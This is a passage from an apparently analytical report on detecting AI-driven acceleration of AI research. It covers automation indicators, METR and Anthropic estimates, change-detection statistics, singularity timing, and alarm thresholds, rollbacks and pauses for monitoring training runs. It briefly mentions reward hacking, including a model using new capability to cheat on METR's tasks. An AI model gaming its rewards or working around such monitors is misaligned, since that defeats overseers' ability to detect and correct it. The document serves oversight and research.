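| Number of researchers | progress speeds up with no extra staff | more computing power |
| How computing power is divided | a growing share runs AI researchers | less demand from customers |
| Computing as a share of research spending | the share rises as progress speeds up | dearer chips or a pay freeze |

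Most of these indicators have no published history, so nobody outside the companies could set a baseline for them. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several together because no single one tracks automation perfectly. For example, a drop in the number of researchers could mean that AI has replaced people or that the company has run out of money, but a drop combined with faster progress would be hard to explain without automation.

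Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing an index of its own. In September 2026 it divided the work of developing its models into 378 task categories, weighted each category by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated each one. According to Chan and colleagues' September paper on intelligence explosions, the share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August, or about 0.7 a month in log-odds.

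Two readings are too few to show whether this rapid growth is speeding up. The share would pass 50 per cent five months after August if it kept rising linearly, or six weeks after August if its log-odds did. The March share is also too small to be reliable. If it was really 0.5 per cent, the log-odds rose by 0.85 a month instead of 0.7. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and Tadepalli points out that the company has not published the task list or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

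Research speed also has to be measured separately from the automated share. If AI did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, a twofold speed-up needs a share of 50 per cent. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that figure as a trigger for revising plans that assume slow progress. The real speed-up could be higher than this calculation gives because AI also helps with tasks that people lead, or lower because experiments take time to run.

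Staff surveys give much larger numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and faster individuals do not make the whole company equally fast. A twelvefold gain on 55 per cent of the work, and none on the rest, would only double the overall pace.

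Timed trials avoid self-reports but can suffer from selection bias. METR (2026) found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19 per cent slower in early 2025. In a later trial, developers who returned took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, though the intervals for both estimates included zero. METR thinks the true gain may be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefited most were less likely to be in the trial. As AI improves, this selection could worsen and make a real acceleration look like a plateau.

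METR has also tried measuring research ability in money. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed in this contest, and the horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300. The measure has no obvious ceiling, but further gains get harder to find, and contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. An agent may therefore have to improve just to keep the same horizon.

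OpenAI tracks how its agents do on real internal work. In September 2026 it announced an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had still intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. A monitor needs to count tasks with and without intervention separately, because a rise in successes could come from more capable agents or from more help by their supervisors.

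### Testing for a twofold acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company tests by asking whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. A doubling caused by something else, such as a larger computing budget, would not count.

The best evidence comes from METR's November report on Anthropic, which drew on internal data and is quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged the pace to be about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

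The interval clearly rules out an unchanged pace but leaves open whether the pace has doubled. It also depends on the break date. If analysts chose October 2025 because the curve seemed to bend there, the uncertainty is larger than the interval shows. METR warned that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 25 per cent higher than the rate METR used, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

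Infobae reports METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which allows a rough version of the full test. The pace is now 1.9 times the old one, and 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. At that share, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old pace for AI alone to have doubled it. At the upper end of METR's interval, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 2.4 times the old one, so a doubling is within the range of uncertainty. The 80 per cent figure is also very uncertain, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

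The hardest part is determining how much of the acceleration AI caused, because nobody can observe the pace Anthropic would have kept without it. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause, but better ideas from people, more staff or new kinds of training data could still account for part of the acceleration. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check how much was due to AI.

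Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is in dispute. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the report and the policy show that it has. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI is speeding up research, but that it is hard to determine by how much. He promised an analysis of where the company stands relative to its policy.

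METR's criticisms of Anthropic's reports give reason to want an outside check. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration then under way.

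Anthropic's estimates also rose quickly over the autumn, from at least 1.5 with Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 with Haiku 5.5. METR later estimated 1.9. These are successive estimates from overlapping data, and METR's is higher than the 1.7 because it includes unreleased models, so the three figures are not points on a rising curve.

### Estimating the strength of the feedback

If the pace of AI progress doubles, the change could be the start of runaway growth or a one-time increase, depending on how much each round of progress adds to the next. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, r, which is how many times AI's efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When AI does all the research, progress accelerates as long as r stays above 1.

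Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing two growth rates. The computing power needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.92. The number of research staff at leading developers grows about 2.4-fold a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.86. The return is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, so doubling the research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

He calculates the capability return from METR's time horizon. He assumes that long research tasks follow a power law, under which each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. Counting only the 46 per cent of horizon growth that comes from better software, he gets a return of 3.45 with the 131-day doubling time. The same formula would give 2.3 for the 196-day trend and 5.1 for the 89-day trend, so the central estimate is above 1 whichever start date is used.

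The intervals around both returns are wide enough to be consistent with either an explosion or none. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, but he stresses that this share is not a probability, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations, so it is the more likely bottleneck.

Knowing the growth of efficiency exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the growth of METR's time horizon exactly would remove almost none. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. METR's well-known time-horizon chart is therefore of little use for judging whether an explosion will occur, and developers publish much less about efficiency growth, which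 would help most.

Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates of r, which come from several fields.

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models, efficiency in training | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Language models, mainly efficiency in use | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

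Only the estimate for training language models has a range entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues explain in their September paper that such figures may be too high because research effort and computing power grew together in the past, so an analyst can credit researchers with gains that needed more computers. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which could make them too low. The count of researchers is also rough, since one of the studies Chan and colleagues use counts everyone who has published a paper in the field.

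None of these estimates can detect runaway growth in real time. They average over years in which people did nearly all the research, and the return could change once AI does most of it. A developer could estimate r more often from its own records of staff, computing power and efficiency, but an estimate from one year of noisy growth rates would still have a wide uncertainty interval.

### Whether current progress is accelerating

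The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic's internal models. In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because Claude Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in computing power might explain the apparent acceleration. Both objections are now weaker. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three more unreleased models between July and October, and METR investigated the computing power explanation and rejected it. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

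Public data do not clearly show the acceleration seen in Anthropic's own series. According to thezvi, someone who sees only released models can still argue that progress took one step up with Mythos and has otherwise kept its old pace. This fits the Epoch index, which has kept rising by about 14 points a year. One explanation is that the acceleration is too recent to appear in released models. Another is that Anthropic has been catching up with its rivals, which would speed up its own series without making the industry's best score rise any faster. If the first explanation is right, the public index should rise above its trend as the internal models are released, which would not necessarily happen under the second.

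The scores may also measure the wrong kind of work. METR's index figures cover tasks with easily checked answers, on which developers can train their models directly. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research is limited mainly by choosing what to study, rapid gains on checkable tasks may speed it up much less than one would expect from the scores.

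In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar argument from OpenAI's records of real work. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This is good evidence against treating METR's horizon as the length of job a company can hand over, but weaker evidence that progress has not accelerated, because the set of tasks was not fixed. As agents improve, staff probably give them vaguer and harder jobs, which lowers the success rate at any given length. OpenAI could separate this effect from changes in the agents' ability by running each new model on a saved sample of its June tasks.

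## How early acceleration can be detected and how much time remains

Acceleration usually starts small. If a metric rises by a hundredth of its usual noise at each step, the first few dozen values look normal, and a detector can raise a reliable alarm only after many small excesses have added up.

### Gradual growth in noise

Suppose healthy values have a standard deviation of σ and, after the change point, their mean rises by s at every step. After k steps the excess is ks, and a value with that excess provides (ks)²/(2σ²) of evidence on average, which is the KL divergence for a shift of that size. The squares 1 + 4 + 9 + … + n² add up to about n³/3, so the total evidence after n steps is about

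s²n³ / (6σ²)

The total grows with the cube of time because each new value provides more evidence than the last. An alarm needs evidence of about ln(ARL), where ARL is the average run length, so

delay ≈ (6 ln ARL)^(1/3) × (σ/s)^(2/3)

With s = 0.01σ and an average run length of 10,000, this gives 3.81 × 21.5, or about 82 steps. By then the mean has risen by 0.82σ, less than one standard deviation of the noise.

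This formula is a heuristic for a known slope and independent values. It is based on a theorem in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) for data that keep changing after the change point. As false alarms become very rare, the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches the time at which the average evidence reaches ln(ARL). At ordinary settings the true delay is probably a little shorter, as it was for CUSUM. An error in the required evidence has little effect on the delay, which varies with the cube root of that evidence. Requiring a fifth less evidence would shorten the delay by only 7 per cent.

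| Rise per step | Delay, average run length 10,000 | Delay, average run length 1 million | Rise in the mean at the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 18 steps | 20 steps | 1.8σ |
| 0.01σ | 82 steps | 94 steps | 0.8σ |
| 0.001σ | 381 steps | 436 steps | 0.4σ |

Growth that is ten times slower takes only 4.6 times as long to detect. A rule that tests single values would need a threshold of 3.7σ for an average run length of 10,000. At a rise of 0.01σ per step, the rule's median delay would be about 164 steps, twice as long.

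If the excess grows exponentially, making false alarms much rarer delays detection only slightly. For a metric whose healthy mean equals one standard deviation of its noise and then grows by 10 per cent per step, the expected evidence is enough for an average run length of 10,000 values before a false alarm after 14 values, 1 million after 15 and 100 million after 16. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) gives the general rule that, under exponential growth, the delay increases only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the average run length.

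As with the mixture of growth rates, CUSUM's single running total no longer works, because new data can change which starting point looks most likely. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the healthy mean is 1 and, once growth begins, the mean increases e-fold at each step. After the values 1 and 0, the evidence favours growth that began at the second value over growth that began at the first. A third value of 10 reverses this. Liang and colleagues therefore recalculate the evidence for every start within a recent window. For the rise of 0.01σ per step, the window would have to cover at least the 82 steps that detection takes.

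### Improvements that arrive at random

Li and colleagues model AI research as a series of improvements that arrive at random times rather than at fixed intervals, and each improvement makes the next likely to arrive sooner. The dates in their October 2026 preprint illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development.

In the model, each improvement multiplies capability A by 1 + h. The wait for the next improvement is exponentially distributed, so the chance of an arrival in the next hour doesn't depend on how long researchers have already waited. The average arrival rate is proportional to A^ε, so each improvement multiplies the rate by (1 + h)^ε and divides the average wait by the same factor. When ε is above 0, the waits shrink fast enough to meet Ord's blow-up condition for discrete steps, so growth is singular.

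Li and colleagues set ε at 0.39, using Chan and colleagues' central estimates of how much research labour helps and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. They set the starting pace at one doubling of capability every 4.5 months. If every improvement is a doubling, the first takes 4.5 months on average, the second takes 3.4 and the third takes 2.6, and the infinite series takes 19.0 months in total. If every improvement is only 1 per cent, the first takes about two days, each later wait is 0.4 per cent shorter than the last, and the series takes 16.7 months.

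### The cube-root law

The test compares two explanations of a record of n waiting times. Either improvements keep arriving at the baseline rate, or the logarithm of the rate rises by a known amount ℓ after each one, where ℓ = ε ln(1 + h). After k improvements the two rates differ by kℓ on the logarithmic scale. For small differences, the next waiting time provides evidence of about (kℓ)²/2, so the total is

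D ≈ ℓ²n³ / 6

This is the same cubic growth as for a metric rising in a straight line, with ℓ in place of s/σ.

The remaining step finds how large D has to be. For a long record of small improvements, the log-likelihood ratio roughly follows a bell curve with a variance of 2D. Its mean is D if research is accelerating and −D if it isn't. The analyst decides by its sign, and the sign is wrong with the probability that a standard normal value exceeds D/√(2D), or √(D/2). Let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with the accepted error probability. Setting √(D/2) equal to z gives D = 2z², and therefore

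n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

At 5 per cent error, z is 1.645 and the first factor is 3.19. The formula gives 129 improvements of 1 per cent, compared with 130 in Li and colleagues' exact calculation. For doublings, it gives 7.6 compared with an exact answer of 9, because the approximation is less accurate when each improvement is large.

The exact results below allow a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 5 per cent chance of a miss. Pace means the arrival rate at the time of the decision, relative to the rate at the start.

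| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to the decision | Average time left | 5–95 per cent range of time left | Pace at the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 | 1.7 times |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 | 3.0 times |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 | 11 times |
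| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 | 89 times |

When improvements are small, the analyst gets many observations before the pace changes much. When improvements come as doublings, even an ideal observer can't be confident until progress is running at eleven times its original pace. If Chan and colleagues' tenfold acceleration counts as an intelligence explosion, the observer becomes confident only after the explosion.

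The size h has no direct counterpart in real data, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so it is hard to know which row is closest to reality. Outsiders see AI progress mainly as large jumps between model releases, but a jump that bundles many small gains is much more informative than one large random event, because the randomness mostly averages out. For example, if an observer saw only the dates of doublings, each made up of about 70 improvements of 1 per cent, two doublings would be enough for roughly 5 per cent error, after about 7.0 months instead of 6.6. Detection takes longer in the model when the research itself depends on a few unpredictable breakthroughs.

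### Why this is not a live alarm

Li and colleagues chose conditions as favourable to the observer as possible. The observer knows the baseline rate and exactly how much faster research gets after each improvement, and sees every improvement as it arrives. Any acceleration begins with the first observation. The observer tests for acceleration once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the observer repeated the test after every improvement, the 5 per cent limit on false alarms would no longer hold, and they would need an anytime-valid alarm or a threshold set for a chosen average run length.

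Detection is considerably harder when the baseline is unknown, because the analyst has to estimate normal progress from the same record that may contain the acceleration. Li and colleagues expect detection to take about 1.59 times as many improvements in this case, though they haven't proved it. For 1 per cent improvements, that means about 207 instead of 130. The average time to the decision rises from 6.6 to about 9.2 months, and the time left falls from 10.1 to about 7.5 months.

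By comparison, not knowing when acceleration will start may add little delay. Suppose the baseline and the increment are known and the analyst accepts one false alarm every ten years, or about every 1,860 improvements of 1 per cent at the baseline rate. The heuristic behind the 82-step example then gives a delay of about 150 improvements, or 7.4 months, after acceleration begins. This rough estimate suggests that a long record of normal research would help a live monitor more than a better guess at when acceleration might start.

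If the increment is unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations can guarantee a low chance of missing it, because very weak acceleration produces almost the same data as steady progress. The analyst therefore has to state the smallest increment worth detecting, just as the working definition of runaway growth sets a minimum growth rate.

### Why the remaining time stays uncertain

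When improvements are large, even an observer who knew every parameter could not predict the date of the singularity precisely. After each improvement, the process restarts in the same form, with all future waits between improvements shortened by the same factor. The remaining time therefore always has the same probability distribution when measured in units of the current average wait.

If every improvement is a doubling, the average remaining time is 4.22 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5–95 per cent range of 2.15 to 7.10 times.

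| Current expected doubling time | Average time left | 5–95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 2 months | 8.4 months | 4.3 to 14.2 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 to 7.1 months |

The range narrows when measured in months, but its upper end stays 3.3 times its lower end. Waiting for more data cannot remove this uncertainty, because it comes from improvements that haven't happened yet.

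The best forecast date also shifts because improvements arrive at random times. During a month without an improvement, the expected remaining time doesn't change, so the date moves a month later. When the first doubling arrives, the expected remaining time drops from 19.0 to 14.5 months, so the date moves 4.5 months earlier. An observer might mistake either shift for evidence about the strength of the feedback.

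The date of an explosion is much more predictable when progress comes in small steps rather than a few big ones. With improvements of 1 per cent, the 5–95 per cent range at the start is 15.5 to 17.9 months. With tenfold improvements, it is 6.9 to 57.0 months, and there is a 20 per cent chance of an explosion within the first year. In each case, the relative width of the range stays constant.

The strength of the feedback is also uncertain. Li and colleagues illustrate this with one published 90 per cent interval for the returns to research effort, from 0.727 to 2.094. Under the distribution they fit to it, there is a 74 per cent chance that returns exceed 1, in which case an explosion eventually happens. The median wait in those cases is 17.3 months in the smooth version of the model, but there is a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of waiting more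 than ten. The average wait is infinite, because returns barely above 1 still lead to an explosion but can delay it almost without limit. A median and a range are therefore more useful in such a forecast than an average date.

All these dates also assume that an improvement speeds up research immediately. In Li and colleagues' delayed model, any fixed delay in that feedback rules out a singularity, so the end date is better read as the time when the equation without a delay stops being a usable description.

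### Planning by doubling time

A constant relative range allows a simple planning rule. If each improvement is a doubling, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least 2.148 current doubling times remain. A response that must be in place before the singularity with that probability has to start while

expected doubling time ≥ preparation time / 2.148

A response that takes twelve months can wait until the expected doubling time has fallen to 5.59 months, while one that takes three months can wait until it has fallen to 1.4 months.

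The calibrated example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too short for the twelve-month response under the 95 per cent rule, since starting at once gives only an 86 per cent chance of finishing in time. Waiting for the 5 per cent test would leave far less time. By the ninth doubling, the expected doubling time is about 12 days, and the 95 per cent rule allows less than a month of preparation. Anyone who needs a year to prepare therefore has to decide whether to begin before acceleration can be confirmed, based on the doubling time and the consequences of being wrong.

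The limit depends on the size of the improvements. If each is 1 per cent, the same twelve-month response can wait until the doubling time implied by the current pace falls to about 3.5 months. With improvements of that size, a planner who waited for the test would still have at least 9.4 months with 95 per cent probability, enough for a nine-month response but not a twelve-month one. The rule assumes the parameters are known, so a cautious planner would start earlier.

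In the smooth version of the model, moving a fixed share θ of automated researchers to other work slows the research and delays the singularity, but does not prevent it. The remaining time is multiplied by (1 − θ)^(−1.4), so moving 20 per cent of them would stretch ten months to almost fourteen, and moving half would stretch it to about 26.

### Fitting a date to the curve

Some analysts skip the detection test and estimate the date of a singularity by fitting a curve that reaches infinity, but this works poorly because very different dates can fit the same data. Suppose a metric is proportional to 1 divided by the time left until its singularity. Between 100 and 20 months before that date, it rises fivefold. A second curve, with a singularity five months later and an exponent of 1.12 instead of 1, can start and end that period at the same values and never differ from the first by more than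 3.5 per cent. An analyst whose measurements are accurate to within 5 per cent would struggle to tell whether 20 or 25 months remained.

World population is the best-known test of such a forecast. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted their 1960 curve to 24 population estimates. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the curve was closer to the real figures in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographic projections were, but the population began to fall behind it around 1993. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the population is just over 8 billion.

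*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) puts the peak growth rate at 2.1 per cent a year in 1970, more than two decades before the population fell behind the fitted curve. Someone monitoring the growth rate could have noticed the end of the acceleration while the curve still seemed to fit.

Johansen and Sornette nevertheless fitted new curves, using data up to 1998. Their main estimate for the singularity was 2052, give or take ten years, and a plain power-law curve gave 2078. Less than four decades of new data had moved the date 26 or 52 years later. They also found that many combinations of parameters fitted almost equally well. They interpreted the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change in how population grows, not as an infinite population, and thought the change might already have begun. This reading is more reasonable, but it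 makes the forecast much harder to prove wrong.

The uncertainty remains large even when the formula is exactly right. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, generated 1,000 artificial price records from a formula with a known singularity, adding noise like that before the 1987 crash in Hong Kong. Averaged over all the records, the estimated date settled on the true one about 60 trading days ahead. But a real analyst has only one record, and for a single record the standard deviation of the estimate was about half the time remaining. With ten months left, a 95 per cent interval would run from now to about twenty months ahead. (Their 80 per cent interval, a third of the remaining time on either side, looks too narrow. With that standard deviation it would contain the date only about half the time.)

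### Looking for oscillations

The formula that Brée and colleagues tested adds oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches, each lasting a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. They are called log-periodic because they are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the remaining time. *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, which defends the method, argues that fitting these oscillations can date the singularity much more precisely, but accepts that false alarms are difficult to avoid. On real share prices, however, Brée and colleagues found that leaving out the oscillations made the date only slightly less precise.

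Few predictions are on record. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law mode* (2010) discusses two that appeared before the expected crash date, one correct and one wrong. *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, a sceptical review, describes a case in which the method predicted a gap of 48 ± 4 between two market lows and the actual gap was 44. The review objects that at least one more low should have followed if the market was approaching a singularity. Correctly predicting the date of one low is therefore weak evidence for the whole pattern.

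Li and colleagues' model also produces log-periodic oscillations, because each equal-sized improvement multiplies the future pace of progress by the same factor. If that factor is 2, the relative size of the main oscillation is only about 3 parts in a thousand trillion. It rises to about 0.3 per cent if the factor is 3.3, and to 11 per cent if the factor is 10. These figures describe an average over many possible histories, aligned by their true explosion dates. An analyst has only one history and doesn't know its explosion date, so in this model the oscillations would almost never help to find that date.

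## Testing the monitoring system and responding to alarms

The delays and false-alarm rates calculated so far depend on assumptions about noise that often don't hold in real training logs. Engineers therefore need to measure a detector's performance on stored runs before relying on it, and decide in advance how to respond to its alarms.

### Replaying stored runs

A fair test gives the detector only the information it would have had at the time:

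1. Split the stored runs by date, using older runs for tuning and newer ones for testing. Runs that resumed from the same checkpoint share a history, so keep them on the same side.
2. Use only the tuning runs to choose the baseline, the threshold and the definition of a real failure, then freeze all three.
3. Feed each test run to the detector one value at a time, with the same reporting lag as in live use, and record every alarm.
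4. Add growth of a known rate to copies of healthy test runs, starting at random steps, and repeat step 3.

To simulate growth of 2 per cent per step, the software multiplies the kth value after the starting point by 1.02ᵏ. It must do this before clipping the values or calculating the baseline. If it calculated a rolling baseline from the unedited log, the detector would seem to catch steady growth that it would miss in real use, where the baseline rises with the metric.

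An edited log, like Fatima's simulated faults, leaves out the feedback between weights and gradients. Engineers should therefore also include a few small training runs with real faults, as Xie and colleagues did for attention.

The results should include false alarms per week, the share of failures missed and the delay of every detection. Suppose a detector catches nine of ten injected episodes, after 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 19, 22, 25 and 60 steps, and misses the tenth. With the miss counted as the longest delay, the median is 18.5 steps, which looks good. But if a rollback has to start within 40 steps to work, the detector fails in two cases out of ten. Alarms before the injected growth begins count as false alarms, because counting them as instant detections would make an oversensitive detector look fast.

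### Why a good test result can mislead

Real runaway growth is rare, so a detector's miss rate can remain uncertain even if it has caught every case, as with Wang's warning rule and its three collapses. If a detector catches ten failures out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent (the upper 95 per cent limit). It would have to catch 59 out of 59 to bring that limit down to 5 per cent. Testing on a thousand injected episodes would give a precise estimate of the miss rate, but only for growth with the same shape as those episodes.

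Rare false alarms are also hard to measure. If a detector gives none in T weeks, the true rate could still be about 3/T per week. Engineers who want at most one false alarm a week across 50 training runs would need 150 run-weeks without any to be confident that the detector meets that target. They could collect these in three weeks by running the detector on all 50 runs and recording its alarms without acting on them.

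A detector can look better than it is when it is tested on data that weren't available at the time. For example, a smoothed curve that averages each value with the 50 before it and the 50 after it starts to rise 50 steps before the metric does, so a detector tested on that curve can seem to detect growth before it starts. Revised data cause a similar problem for capability indicators. Someone who tests an alarm rule on METR's current time horizons is using the March 2026 correction even for dates before it was available.

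A finished model's log also leaves out many failures, such as the K2-Horizon flagship's loss spikes on discarded branches. The start of a failure may be unclear too. In the reward-hacking run, the onset fell anywhere from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds, so an alarm at step 400 could be 99 steps late or 43 steps early.

### An alarm budget for a thousand series

Suppose a developer monitors 20 metrics on each of 50 concurrent training runs, or 1,000 series. If each detector averages 10,000 steps between false alarms, the developer will get a false alarm about every ten steps. At ten seconds per step, that is about 864 a day.

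A week contains 60,480 steps at that speed, so limiting false alarms to one a week across all 1,000 series requires an average run length of about 60 million steps for each. Raising the average run length from 10,000 steps to 60 million roughly doubles the delay, because delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length and ln(60 million)/ln(10,000) is 1.9. For CUSUM and a shift of one standard deviation, Siegmund's formula gives delays of 15 and 32 steps, a difference of about three minutes.

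The false-alarm budget can be split unevenly between series. If the ten most important series share half of the weekly false alarms and the other 990 share the rest, the delay falls to 25 steps for the ten and rises only to 34 for the others.

All these figures assume independent, normally distributed noise. Sixty million steps is about as long as 134 pretraining runs like the flagship's, so nobody can check an average run length that long on a single series. The engineers should therefore adjust the thresholds until the replayed runs give an acceptable number of false alarms.

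### Combining metrics that move together

Dependence between metrics doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them cluster. One difficult batch can raise the loss, the gradient norm and several attention values at once. The software should group alarms from the same run into one incident. If a typical incident contains five alarms, the engineers can allow five alarms a week and still investigate only one incident.

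Combining evidence from several metrics can shorten the detection delay, but the gain is smaller when the metrics are positively correlated. Suppose two metrics both shift upwards by one standard deviation. The second doubles the evidence per step if the two are independent, but adds only 11 per cent if their correlation is 0.8. A detector that treated these correlated metrics as independent would give too many false alarms.

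Another option is to require two metrics to agree before the alarm goes off. If false alarms on each were independent and occurred on one step in 1,000, they would coincide on one step in a million. But if a shared cause produces 30 per cent of the false alarms, requiring agreement removes only 70 per cent of them. Requiring agreement also makes the detector as slow as the slower metric. In the QK-Guard experiments, waiting for the loss to agree would have wasted the early warning from the attention logits.

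Requiring more than one metric to agree is best for disruptive responses. A single metric can trigger extra logging, while pausing training might require a second metric that comes from different software or measures a different part of the system.

### Finding the cause

After an alarm, engineers can work down the table and stop when a check explains the whole change. The checks that take the least effort come first, and the later ones are only meaningful if the earlier ones have found nothing wrong.

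| Possible cause | Check | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Logging or evaluation fault | recalculate the value from stored data with separate code, or retest an old model | the recalculated value is normal, or the old model's score has jumped too |
| Planned change | run the checkpoint from before the change on the new data or tasks, without updating its weights | the value moves by the same amount |
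| Numerical instability | inspect unclipped gradients and attention logits, and replay the steps in higher precision | these values are growing too, or the growth disappears in the replay |
| Reward hacking | rescore recent answers to held-out tasks with a trusted scorer | the training reward has risen but the trusted score has not |
| Real capability gain | test the model on new tasks that played no part in training | the gain appears there too |

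The check for planned changes doesn't work for a new learning rate, because the new rate affects the metric only as the weights change. The engineers need to compare the metric with a forecast based on the schedule instead. Instability from an excessive learning rate can persist when the run is replayed in higher precision, so they can't rule out that cause just because the replay didn't remove the instability.

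Several causes can also occur together. A model may become more capable and use some of its new ability to cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on METR's tasks suggest. After confirming a capability gain, the engineers still have to find out whether it is causing further gains before they can conclude that growth is runaway.

### Matching the response to its cost

Fast growth leaves no time for all five checks, so software needs to take small, reversible steps before anyone knows the cause. One CUSUM detector can have a separate threshold for each response. The table again assumes 1,000 series with well-behaved noise and a shift of one standard deviation.

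| Response | False alarms accepted across all series | CUSUM threshold | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| More logging | one an hour | 10.9 | 22 steps |
| Save an extra checkpoint | one a day | 14.1 | 29 steps |
| Roll back | one a week | 16.1 | 32 steps |
| Pause the run | one a year | 20.0 | 40 steps |

Training pauses only 18 steps, or three minutes, after the extra logging starts, even though false alarms are thousands of times rarer for pausing than for logging. If the growth speeds up, the gap would usually be even shorter.

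Responding to an alarm is worthwhile if the probability of a real failure is greater than the time the response takes divided by the time it would save if the failure were real. For example, a rollback that takes 25 minutes and would save a day's work is worthwhile when the probability is above 1.7 per cent. A one-day pause that would save two days' work is worthwhile only above 50 per cent. With one false alarm a week and one real failure every five weeks, one alarm in six is real, which justifies the rollback but not the pause.

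Rolling back to the latest checkpoint isn't always enough. If the alarm comes 32 steps after growth begins and the software saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, there is a 13 per cent chance that it saved one during the growth. The software should therefore keep several older checkpoints, and the extra checkpoint it saves after an alarm should never replace them.

Watching what a model does takes much more computing than logging another number. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Larger responses to alarms can delay whole models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to customers. The company has also paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

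### What companies would have to disclose

Outsiders can't monitor acceleration inside a company without its data. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues urge policymakers to consider requiring companies to send standardised reports to governments and outside auditors.

| Question | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| How likely is an intelligence explosion? | how much computing power, data, slow processes and hard-to-automate tasks limit progress; how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers |
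| Has one begun? | the share of research contributions that AI produces; the pace of progress, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency |
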